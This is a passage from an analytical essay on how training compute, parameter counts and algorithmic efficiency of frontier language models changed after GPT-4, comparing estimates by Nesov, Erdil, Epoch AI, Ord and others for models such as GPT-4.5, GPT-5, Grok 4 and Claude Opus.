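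Price depends on active parameters divided by utilisation, which changed little, from 650 ÷ 0.65 = 1,000 billion before to 450 ÷ 0.4 = 1,125 billion now. Customers therefore can't tell from their bills whether they are using a large model on busy chips or a smaller one on chips that are idle more often.

Other combinations would fit the disclosure just as well. Keeping the compute at 7.3 × 10²⁵ and the quotient at 1,000 billion gives:

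| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Utilisation in serving |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 320 billion | 32% |
| 60 | 450 billion | 45% |
| 30 | 640 billion | 64% |

The last row has almost exactly the size and utilisation that Nesov started with. A ratio of 30 tokens per parameter would be low by his assumptions for a sparse model, but nothing Anthropic said excludes it. The disclosure contradicts his compute figure, but his original parameter count is still possible. He reached his new figure of 450 billion by judging which assumptions were most likely to be wrong.

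He also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining existing models between releases, so several products may be different stages of the same base model. On this view, Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5, and Opus 5.0 could be an early stage of Opus 5.5 that took less compute than Opus 4.8. If he is right, outsiders can't assume that each product had its own training run or that a later version used more compute.

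The correction also changes Nesov's forecasts. Anthropic has postponed pretraining a large model to January 2027. Nesov had expected the model to take 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but he now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit.

### Did the next generation outgrow GPT-4?

In December 2024, Erdil thought GPT-4o had only about 200 billion parameters, but he forecast that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Two years later, outsiders can't properly check this forecast because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models.

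The evidence from open models is mixed. Kimi K3 has more total parameters than GPT-4's leaked figure of 1.8 trillion, DeepSeek V4-Pro has slightly fewer, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has far fewer. All three have far fewer active parameters than GPT-4. But Erdil was writing about frontier models, and the developers of open models have less compute.

Some evidence suggests that newer closed models have more total parameters than GPT-4, but it doesn't settle the matter. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* cites Elon Musk's claim that xAI was still training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, three to six times GPT-4's size. Nesov's revised estimate would also make Opus larger than GPT-4. He estimates 450 billion active parameters and assumes a sparsity factor of 8, which implies 3.6 trillion in total. Even with 320 billion active parameters, Opus would have 2.6 trillion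 in total. But the sparsity factor is also a guess, and with a factor of 4, the revised estimate would give Opus 1.8 trillion parameters, the same as GPT-4.

Erdil was probably right about the largest closed models by 2026. Whether he was right about most closed models depends on mid-sized ones such as Sonnet, for which there is even less evidence.

### How far off each method can be

| Basis of the estimate | What it gives | Size of the error |
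|---|---|---|
| Published active parameters and training tokens | Training compute | About 10%, more with very long texts |
| Published chips and running time, with assumed utilisation | Training compute | Typically a factor of 1.4 |
| Reported cost of the run | Training compute | About a factor of 3 either way |
| Benchmark scores | Training compute | A factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes 5, often too high for efficient models |
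| Price and speed | Total parameters | A factor of 2 by Erdil's reckoning, and 4 if the developer uses an undisclosed speed-up |
| Presumed hardware, prices and margins | Compute and active parameters | At least a factor of 3 too high for Opus 4, if Anthropic's limit covers it |

These errors do not average out when estimators borrow from one another, because an error in one estimate carries into the estimates based on it. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from a range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Sonnet 4 might be larger and that Opus 4 was larger again, and arrived at 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a probable range of 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶.

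Training compute figures are firm only for models whose developers published the inputs, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. For the leading closed developers, only limits are known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations. Estimates of the compute used for Mythos and Fable are guesses, as are estimates of any Claude model's active parameters, total parameters and training tokens.

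The limits are still informative because they avoid the circularity of imputing compute from benchmark scores. If the leaked figure of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 4.6 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by August 2022.

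## By which measures did pretraining stop growing after GPT-4?

After GPT-4, the most widely used models had fewer parameters, and their training compute barely grew. The leading models of 2024 probably had far fewer parameters than GPT-4, and most leading models up to September 2025 were trained with less than three times its compute. The largest training runs did grow, mostly in one jump in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a little over 20 times. These larger models were seldom the best available, so anyone following only the best models would have seen a plateau in compute.

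### Who claims what

In December 2024, Erdil argued that the total parameters of leading models had stopped growing after GPT-4. He did not make the same claim about compute. Total parameters had grown tenfold in the two years and nine months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and at that pace the leading models of late 2024 would have had about four times as many as GPT-4. Erdil instead guessed, from speed and price, that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than a quarter. The sizes of open models also supported his claim. The best two at the time, by the ranking he used, were Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are dense models with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both did better overall than the original GPT-4.

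Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) claims that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as examples. The evidence is decent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic has described its cost, but thin for o3. In its mid-2025 list of large models, Epoch AI judged that o3's training probably took more than 10²⁵ operations but gave no figure.

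Vladimir Nesov estimated a similar limit from the size of training clusters. He believed that until 2024 nobody had a training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in four months. He therefore put the models in use in 2023 and 2024 at between 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, or at most five times GPT-4. This is an upper limit, because a developer need not use its whole cluster for one model for four months. Unlike Epoch AI's imputed figures, it does not depend on benchmark scores.

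The philosopher Toby Ord made the broadest version of this claim in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), where he wrote that the scale-up of pretraining had "stalled out" over the previous year or two and called this the end of the most important trend in modern AI. His claim is about the trend itself, not just the group of models that Erdil and Epoch AI described, and it is harder to reconcile with the largest training runs.

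### The largest runs kept growing, in one jump

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The estimate is based on the top five models.

Growth in training compute slowed for a while after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which an average starting in 2020 could hide. Among the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that have a compute figure and came out before the end of 2024, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used the most compute, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations. That was 2.3 times as much as GPT-4, whereas fivefold annual growth would have given about 17 times as much by the end of 2024. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, nine times as many as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 averaged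 almost fivefold a year, but nearly all of the increase came with Grok 3, after several companies had built clusters of around 100,000 H100s.

After another pause, Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Epoch AI names as the largest known training run. The compute used in the largest run grew 3.8-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, compared with 4.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By this measure, pretraining growth slowed slightly after GPT-4 but did not stop.

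Even 3.8 may be too high for pretraining alone, because the Grok 4 figure also includes reinforcement learning. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Ord cites a chart from xAI's launch video suggesting that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Its pretraining would then have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, 11 times GPT-4's total. But by the estimate for Grok 3, the older model's pretraining was nearly twice as large. Either xAI cut back its pretraining, one of the estimates is off, or the bars in the chart do not represent operations.

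### Why the largest models were not the leading ones

A model's quality depends on its data, design and post-training as well as its compute. A sample of the best models therefore tends to favor developers that used their compute well, while a sample of the largest models tends to include some that did not. The best models will therefore show less growth in compute than the largest, even if every developer is scaling up.

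xAI's models fit this description. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the publication that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" a result. Ord ranked xAI's model about fifth, although xAI had scaled up the most.

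Epoch AI gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as its example of a model that passed three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. But Epoch's own list has a preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations for Behemoth, which was still in training, and that is about 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 3 would have been a better example.

Time also separates the two groups. Nesov tracks the speed of the largest training systems rather than the size of finished models:

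| Year | Largest training system | Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips in GB200 and GB300 racks | 10²¹ |

This is growth of about 12-fold every two years, or 3.5-fold a year, with no pause after GPT-4. But a developer needs months to train a model on a new system and more months to post-train it. The models on sale in 2024 were trained on systems from 2022 and 2023, so they showed little of the growth already under way.

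### Seven models side by side

In the table below, "disclosed" means the developer published the figure or the numbers needed to calculate it. "Reported" figures come from leaks, and "estimated" figures are outsiders' inferences.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 280 billion (reported) | 13 trillion (reported) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (reported) |
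| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 200 billion (estimated) | unknown | unknown | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (estimated) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion (disclosed) | 405 billion (disclosed) | 15.6 trillion (disclosed) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (disclosed) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion (disclosed) | 37 billion (disclosed) | 14.8 trillion (disclosed) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (disclosed) |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | unknown | unknown | unknown | about 2 × 10²⁶ (estimated) |
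| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 3 trillion (disclosed) | unknown | unknown | 5 × 10²⁶, with reinforcement learning (estimated) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | unknown | unknown | unknown | less than GPT-4.5 (estimated) |

**Total parameters** fell after GPT-4 and then rose. GPT-4 is the largest of the four models released by the end of 2024, and the other three have between 11% and 37% as many parameters. That supports Erdil's claim for the period he was writing about. But in November 2025 Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, about 1.7 times GPT-4's reported total. OpenAI has given no figure for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

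A calculation by Nesov, in a comment on the 2025 LessWrong essay *How to update if pre-training is dead*, suggests how large GPT-4.5 could have been. He considered a model with a sparsity factor of 8 and a pretraining budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what GPT-4.5 would have had if OpenAI trained it in 8-bit arithmetic. He assumed the best ratio for such a model is 120 training tokens per active parameter. The 6ND rule then gives about 830 billion active parameters and 7 trillion in total. If GPT-4.5 were anything like this, total parameters would have grown almost fourfold since GPT-4. But the model would also have needed 100 trillion training tokens, more than six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so OpenAI may well have chosen a different balance of parameters and tokens.

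The highest known number of **active parameters** rose by 45% from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, but only because Meta chose a dense design. DeepSeek-V3 uses less than a seventh as many active parameters as GPT-4.

**Training tokens** increased by only 14% and 20% in the two models that can be compared with GPT-4. GPT-4's reported count includes repeated passages, so the amount of distinct text may have grown more.

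Whether **training compute** grew after GPT-4 depends on the model. The lowest figure is a seventh of GPT-4's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B used about 1.7 times as much as GPT-4, GPT-4.5 about ten times and Grok 4, the highest, about 23 times. Training compute is the only column with an entry for every model, though GPT-5's is only an upper limit.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (2025), every model the company had released in the two years since GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 was its first public attempt at a larger one. It was poorly received, and OpenAI's own launch video showed small gains over GPT-4o and lower scores than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much to use. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer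 he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had considered that a disaster.

OpenAI has not published the model's compute, but the usual estimate of ten times GPT-4 is consistent with estimates of the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 6 to 26 times GPT-4. Both ends of the range are unlikely, because the low end combines the smallest cluster with the shortest run and the high end combines the largest with the longest. Using 8-bit arithmetic could raise these figures.

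Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has a much lower number, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's training compute and about half the bottom of the hardware range. This figure apparently comes from benchmark scores, so it is weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI used.

#### Did its scores fit the trend?

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests whether GPT-4.5 performed worse than its compute would predict. It bases the prediction on Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months. Meta's methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. The essay fits a line to the models' benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extends it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times the essay's own estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.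 GPT-4.5 scores on or above the line.

A second version of the test uses GPT-4's scores to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have improved. It assumes that efficiency improved fourfold a year for two years. Combined with ten times the compute, this gives a 160-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the extra compute accounts for less than half of that increase. The result was very similar to that of the first version.

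Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on roughly the same amount of text, so the smaller ones were heavily overtrained and scored lower than they could have for the compute used. This makes the Llama line steeper and, in that respect, a demanding standard. The line is also lenient in another respect, because Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for its level of ability, and an efficient developer's model should score above the line.

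Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, GPT-4.5 did about as well as the fairly efficient models behind Epoch AI's curves would have done with 30% of its compute. This gap, a factor of 3.4, is within the method's range of error. GPT-4.5 may therefore have performed somewhat worse than an efficient developer's model would have with the same compute, but its scores do not show that returns to pretraining had collapsed.

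Much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from the choice of comparison. Users had gone from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one big step, but by the time GPT-4.5 came out they had already used GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. Nesov thought that some of these had taken about four times GPT-4's compute, and that GPT-4.5 had therefore taken only about three times as much as its real competitors. A reader of *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argued that post-training had become more effective and more focused on particular tests between generations, and that outsiders cannot remove its effect without access to the base models, which is a problem for both sides.

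### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the pattern of each new GPT using more training compute than the last. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, and attributes the choice to a change in the improvements that compute could produce.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind.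 The tenfold estimate is rough, based on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch AI attributes that to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning is slow and expensive with a large model, and developers need many experiments to make it work, as well as suitable tasks and data, which take time to build. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's lead in coding and from customers who had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5.

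Serving cost probably mattered too, though Epoch AI is unsure how much, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly the next step if each GPT generation needed 100 times more compute than the last, would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller, because its spending on research and development compute was growing. Epoch AI estimates that this spending, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of OpenAI's projections.

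Developers could save compute only once by scaling up post-training instead of pretraining. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. Ord calculates that going from 1% to 10% raises total training compute by less than a tenth, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in training compute to resume, because scaling post-training would no longer take much less compute than a bigger pretraining run.

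### Ord and Nesov

When readers challenged his statement that pretraining had stalled, Ord separated three things that people tend to run together:

- **Scaling laws** relate a model's size, data and compute to its error in predicting text of the kind it trained on.
- **Growth in compute** is how much more compute developers use for pretraining each year.
- **The practical value of scaling** is how much more useful a model becomes with each tenfold increase in compute.

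Ord thinks the scaling laws may still be holding without any deviation. But he says that growth in compute for frontier models has dropped from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, that each tenfold increase now brings less benefit, and that together these changes have roughly halved how much pretraining contributes to AI progress. He is referring only to what companies gain by adding chips, and counts more efficient ways to pretrain as a different kind of progress.

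Ord's growth figures depend on the starting point. Compute rose about 100-fold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but the first two steps took two years in total and the third took nearly three. Growth had therefore already slowed to about fivefold a year before GPT-4. After GPT-4, training compute for the leading models grew at less than 30% of that pace, measured in orders of magnitude per year, while compute for the largest known runs grew at 87% of it. Ord's "halved" lies between the two and is a fair summary for someone who cares about both groups, but much of the fall from "more than tenfold" happened before GPT-4.

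Ord uses an analogy to explain the fall in practical value. If a model trained on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes, its prediction error would keep falling as the scaling laws require, but it would learn almost nothing more of use. He argues that GPT-4-level models had already trained on most of the books ever written, and that adding more Reddit comments may not help much. A critic objected that the gains were not trivial, since GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on the programming test SWE-bench. Ord replied that this gain amounted to about half of one benchmark, whereas GPT-4 had forced people to invent new benchmarks, but he accepted that the evidence was subjective.

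Nesov replies that growth in compute never slowed and that people are judging it too early. By his figures, the largest training systems will be 1,700 to 3,500 times as fast in 2028–2030 as in 2022. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4.5 covered about a third of that increase. He also blames hardware for its poor showing. The 72-chip racks that make it practical to serve very large models, or to train them with reinforcement learning, were only just arriving. GPT-4.5 never became a reasoning model, so nobody had seen how well one built on its pretraining would perform.

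Ord found this unconvincing as a defence of GPT-4.5. He asked why OpenAI, if it believed in the model, had not given its most expensive system the best post-training it had. If the model was too slow or too expensive for that, he argued, then that is a real drawback of scaling up. He treats the difficulty of serving large models as part of the explanation for the stall, while Nesov treats it as a temporary obstacle. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a model that a company cannot afford to sell should count as growth.

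Nesov later argued that pretraining growth had finally reached leading models in late 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at perhaps 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute. After Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, he cut his estimate for the Opus 4 models to 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 3.3 times GPT-4's compute. This revision weakens his argument, because it puts Opus 4.5 close to Epoch AI's threefold limit and leaves only Gemini 3 Pro as an example. He also conceded that growth would slow, since training costs were rising about sixfold every two years and he doubted that companies could finance more than two or three further years of such increases.

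### What a plateau can tell forecasters

The dispute matters because many people expect AI to improve quickly on the grounds that more compute has always made models better. That expectation is wrong if companies scaled up a lot after GPT-4 and their models improved little, but if companies barely scaled up, the period can't be used to test it.

A rough calculation shows how little growth there was to judge by. It assumes that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. GPT-4 used 69 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of 1.84 orders of magnitude.

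| Increase over GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude | Expected gain, relative to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (upper limit for most leading models) | 0.48 | 26% |
| 10 times (GPT-4.5) | 1.0 | 54% |
| 23 times (Grok 4, all training) | 1.36 | 74% |

If returns to scale were unchanged, scale alone should have given users of the leading models about a quarter of the improvement they saw between GPT-3 and GPT-4, spread over two and a half years. Improvement that slow is easy to mistake for a halt. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 should have shown more improvement, and they are the only real evidence of lower returns, but post-training and efficiency complicate the evidence from both.

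Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent model releases, which made each step look small. Since GPT-5 probably used far less than 100 times GPT-4's compute, most of the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 cannot have come from scale.

Ord traced part of the rapid progress after 2024 to longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. On the hardest problems in MATH, the newer model gained 34 percentage points, of which 28 came from writing up to 30 times as much reasoning and six from giving better answers at the same length. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a set of science questions and 92% on a mathematics competition. The pace of progress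 after 2024, whether fast or slow, is therefore poor evidence of the returns to pretraining.

*How to update if pre-training is dead* draws a more pessimistic lesson. It argues that if the success of scaling made people more confident that AI would soon match humans across the board, the end of scaling should make them less confident by the same amount. Probability theory requires the two shifts to balance when weighted by their probabilities, so they can differ in size. Suppose someone gives human-level AI by 2030 a 50% chance and is 80% sure that scaling will keep working. If success would raise the forecast to 55%, failure must lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. People who were confident in scaling should therefore lower their forecasts after a failure by more than the essay suggests.

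But only a failure of scaling would count as evidence, not a period in which companies did little scaling. One reader also objected that pretraining does not need to continue forever, only until it produces base models good enough to automate AI research after reinforcement learning.

A plateau can still lengthen forecasts if a shortage of chips, money or text prevents compute from growing again. Progress would then lose one of its sources, however good the returns on more compute would have been. The effect depends on what can replace that growth, and in *How well does RL scale*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning cannot. He estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in the compute spent on answering, and that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does. Matching the gain from one GPT generation would therefore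 take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. A commenter thought the penalty was smaller, which would lower the figure to between 1,000 and 10,000. Ord's figure combines two rough conversions, so the lower range is as credible as his, but even a 1,000-fold increase is out of reach for a company whose reinforcement learning already costs as much as its pretraining.

The period since GPT-4 does not show how much models would improve if growth resumed. Nesov calculated that the training systems of 2028–2030 would be 120 to 250 times as fast as the one behind GPT-4.5. That increase of 2.1 to 2.4 orders of magnitude is a little larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and he argued that nobody can predict its effect from the threefold difference between GPT-4.5 and its competitors.

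## How much more did a unit of training compute achieve each year?

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability probably fell by a factor of between two and ten each year after GPT-4, and the two most useful estimates are three and six. At those rates, matching a model trained in September 2025 on three times GPT-4's compute would have taken 47 to 265 times GPT-4's compute at March 2023 efficiency. Effective compute could therefore have grown a lot while FLOP counts stayed nearly flat. But the sixfold estimate includes gains from post-training, and the threefold estimate comes from years when compute was rising fast. In experiments on small models with compute held fixed, efficiency rose just under twofold a year, mostly because of better data.

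### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier. In a review of the evidence, Epoch AI calls growth in the multiplier "software progress" rather than the more common "algorithmic progress" because the growth includes gains from better data.

Over the two and a half years from GPT-4's release to September 2025, a threefold annual gain in efficiency compounds to 3^2.5 = 15.6, and a sixfold gain to 6^2.5 = 88. For a model with three times GPT-4's training compute, the upper limit for most leading models of the period, effective compute relative to GPT-4 is

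3 × 15.6 = 47 or 3 × 88 = 265.

Matching such a model with the methods of March 2023 would have taken between 1.0 × 10²⁷ and 5.8 × 10²⁷ operations, at least twice as many as all of Grok 4's training. The table compares this period with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming that efficiency improved at the same rate in both.

| Growth in | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2.75 years) | GPT-4 to September 2025 (2.5 years) | Second step relative to the first, in orders of magnitude |
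|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 69 times | 3 times | 26% |
| Effective compute, at 3 times a year | 1,400 times | 47 times | 53% |
| Effective compute, at 6 times a year | 9,500 times | 265 times | 61% |

Growth slowed by every measure, but much less in effective compute than in FLOP. Someone who expected progress to follow effective compute should have expected a little over half the improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-4, rather than the quarter implied by FLOP.

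### Estimates from existing models

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. The estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI, whose reviewer helped to write the paper, concedes that correcting for this could slow the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

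Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had a different problem to solve. Models soon reach full marks on any one benchmark, so no single test covers many years. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one ability scale. On that scale, a model's ability is

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

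The result depends heavily on which Llama family k comes from. Llama 2 gives a fourfold annual gain and Llama 3.1 gives about 20-fold, within an overall range of 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold a year when they looked only at the models with the best methods, rather than those with the best scores.

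A high effective-compute multiplier is not evidence that scaling still worked as well as before. Because k is in the denominator of the formula, efficiency appears to grow faster when extra compute helps less. If returns to scale had fallen after GPT-4, the change would have appeared as faster progress in efficiency.

### Catching up with an old model

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, asked how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on Artificial Analysis's index and, for each score level, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Across the 12 lines, the median fall was 16-fold per year. The weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60×.

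The weighted average depends heavily on the most extreme line, and drops from 57 to 25 without it. The lines ranged from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold one, and some were based on only two or three models.

Scher repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 after a reader objected that they were driving the result. Both used a lot of compute for their level of ability, so later developers could easily match them with less. Without them, the average was 44 and the median was still 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. The result is still in doubt for other reasons. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to answering. Scher also had to leave out closed models with no good compute estimate. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the compute needed to reach that level later fell less steeply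 than it appeared to.

The reader's and Scher's estimates ended up fairly close. The reader predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher's overall guess for catch-up was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Catch-up rates should not be used to calculate effective compute at the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can learn from the model it is trying to match. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the compute to train, a multiplier of more than 30. But this kind of distillation does not help anyone build a model better than the best existing one.

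Comparing models released very close together can also produce absurd rates of improvement. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. The gap arose because OpenAI had been more efficient than xAI all along, not because it found a fivefold improvement in that month.

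*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another estimate, and the Epoch AI review adds its author's best guess. The ranges below are as the review lists them, except for the catch-up estimate.

| Estimate | Basis | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
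| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 3 times (2 to 40) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | Mostly pretraining | 6 times (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement | All training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, with post-training and distillation | 16 times (median), 57 times (average) |

The estimates use different methods, so their agreement on "several times a year" is some evidence for that rate. It is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be, because the estimates share authors and draw on many of the same models. A simpler comparison also supports the rate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, and Epoch AI derives an annual gain of two- to fivefold from the difference. Amodei's rule of thumb, fourfold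 a year, is in the same range.

### Better data or better models?

None of these estimates shows where the gain came from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs have so much in common.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that much of the gain came from data, but admitted to having no detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by training small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. (This Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the Patel of SemiAnalysis.) The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open dense model. The text collections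 range from 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to a far larger collection filtered by a classifier that had learned which text improves models.

Pretraining loss depends on the text, so the models were compared by their average score on ten fairly easy tests instead. With 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were nearly independent, since a statistical model that only added the effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

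Multiplying the separate gains gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. At this rate, a model trained in September 2025 with three times GPT-4's compute would have had about 15 times GPT-4's effective compute, compared with 47 times at the usual rate of threefold a year.

The experiment has the advantage of comparing old and new methods at the same compute, but it was small. GPT-4's reported training compute was two million times larger. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer training for a long time would have to repeat it. However, the 3.7-fold figure probably understates the benefit of work on model design. Much of that work made very large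 runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, which doesn't help a small run.

A twelvefold gain from data may also be too high even for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large comparison of training datasets found most of the older web datasets within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

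### Gains that grow with scale

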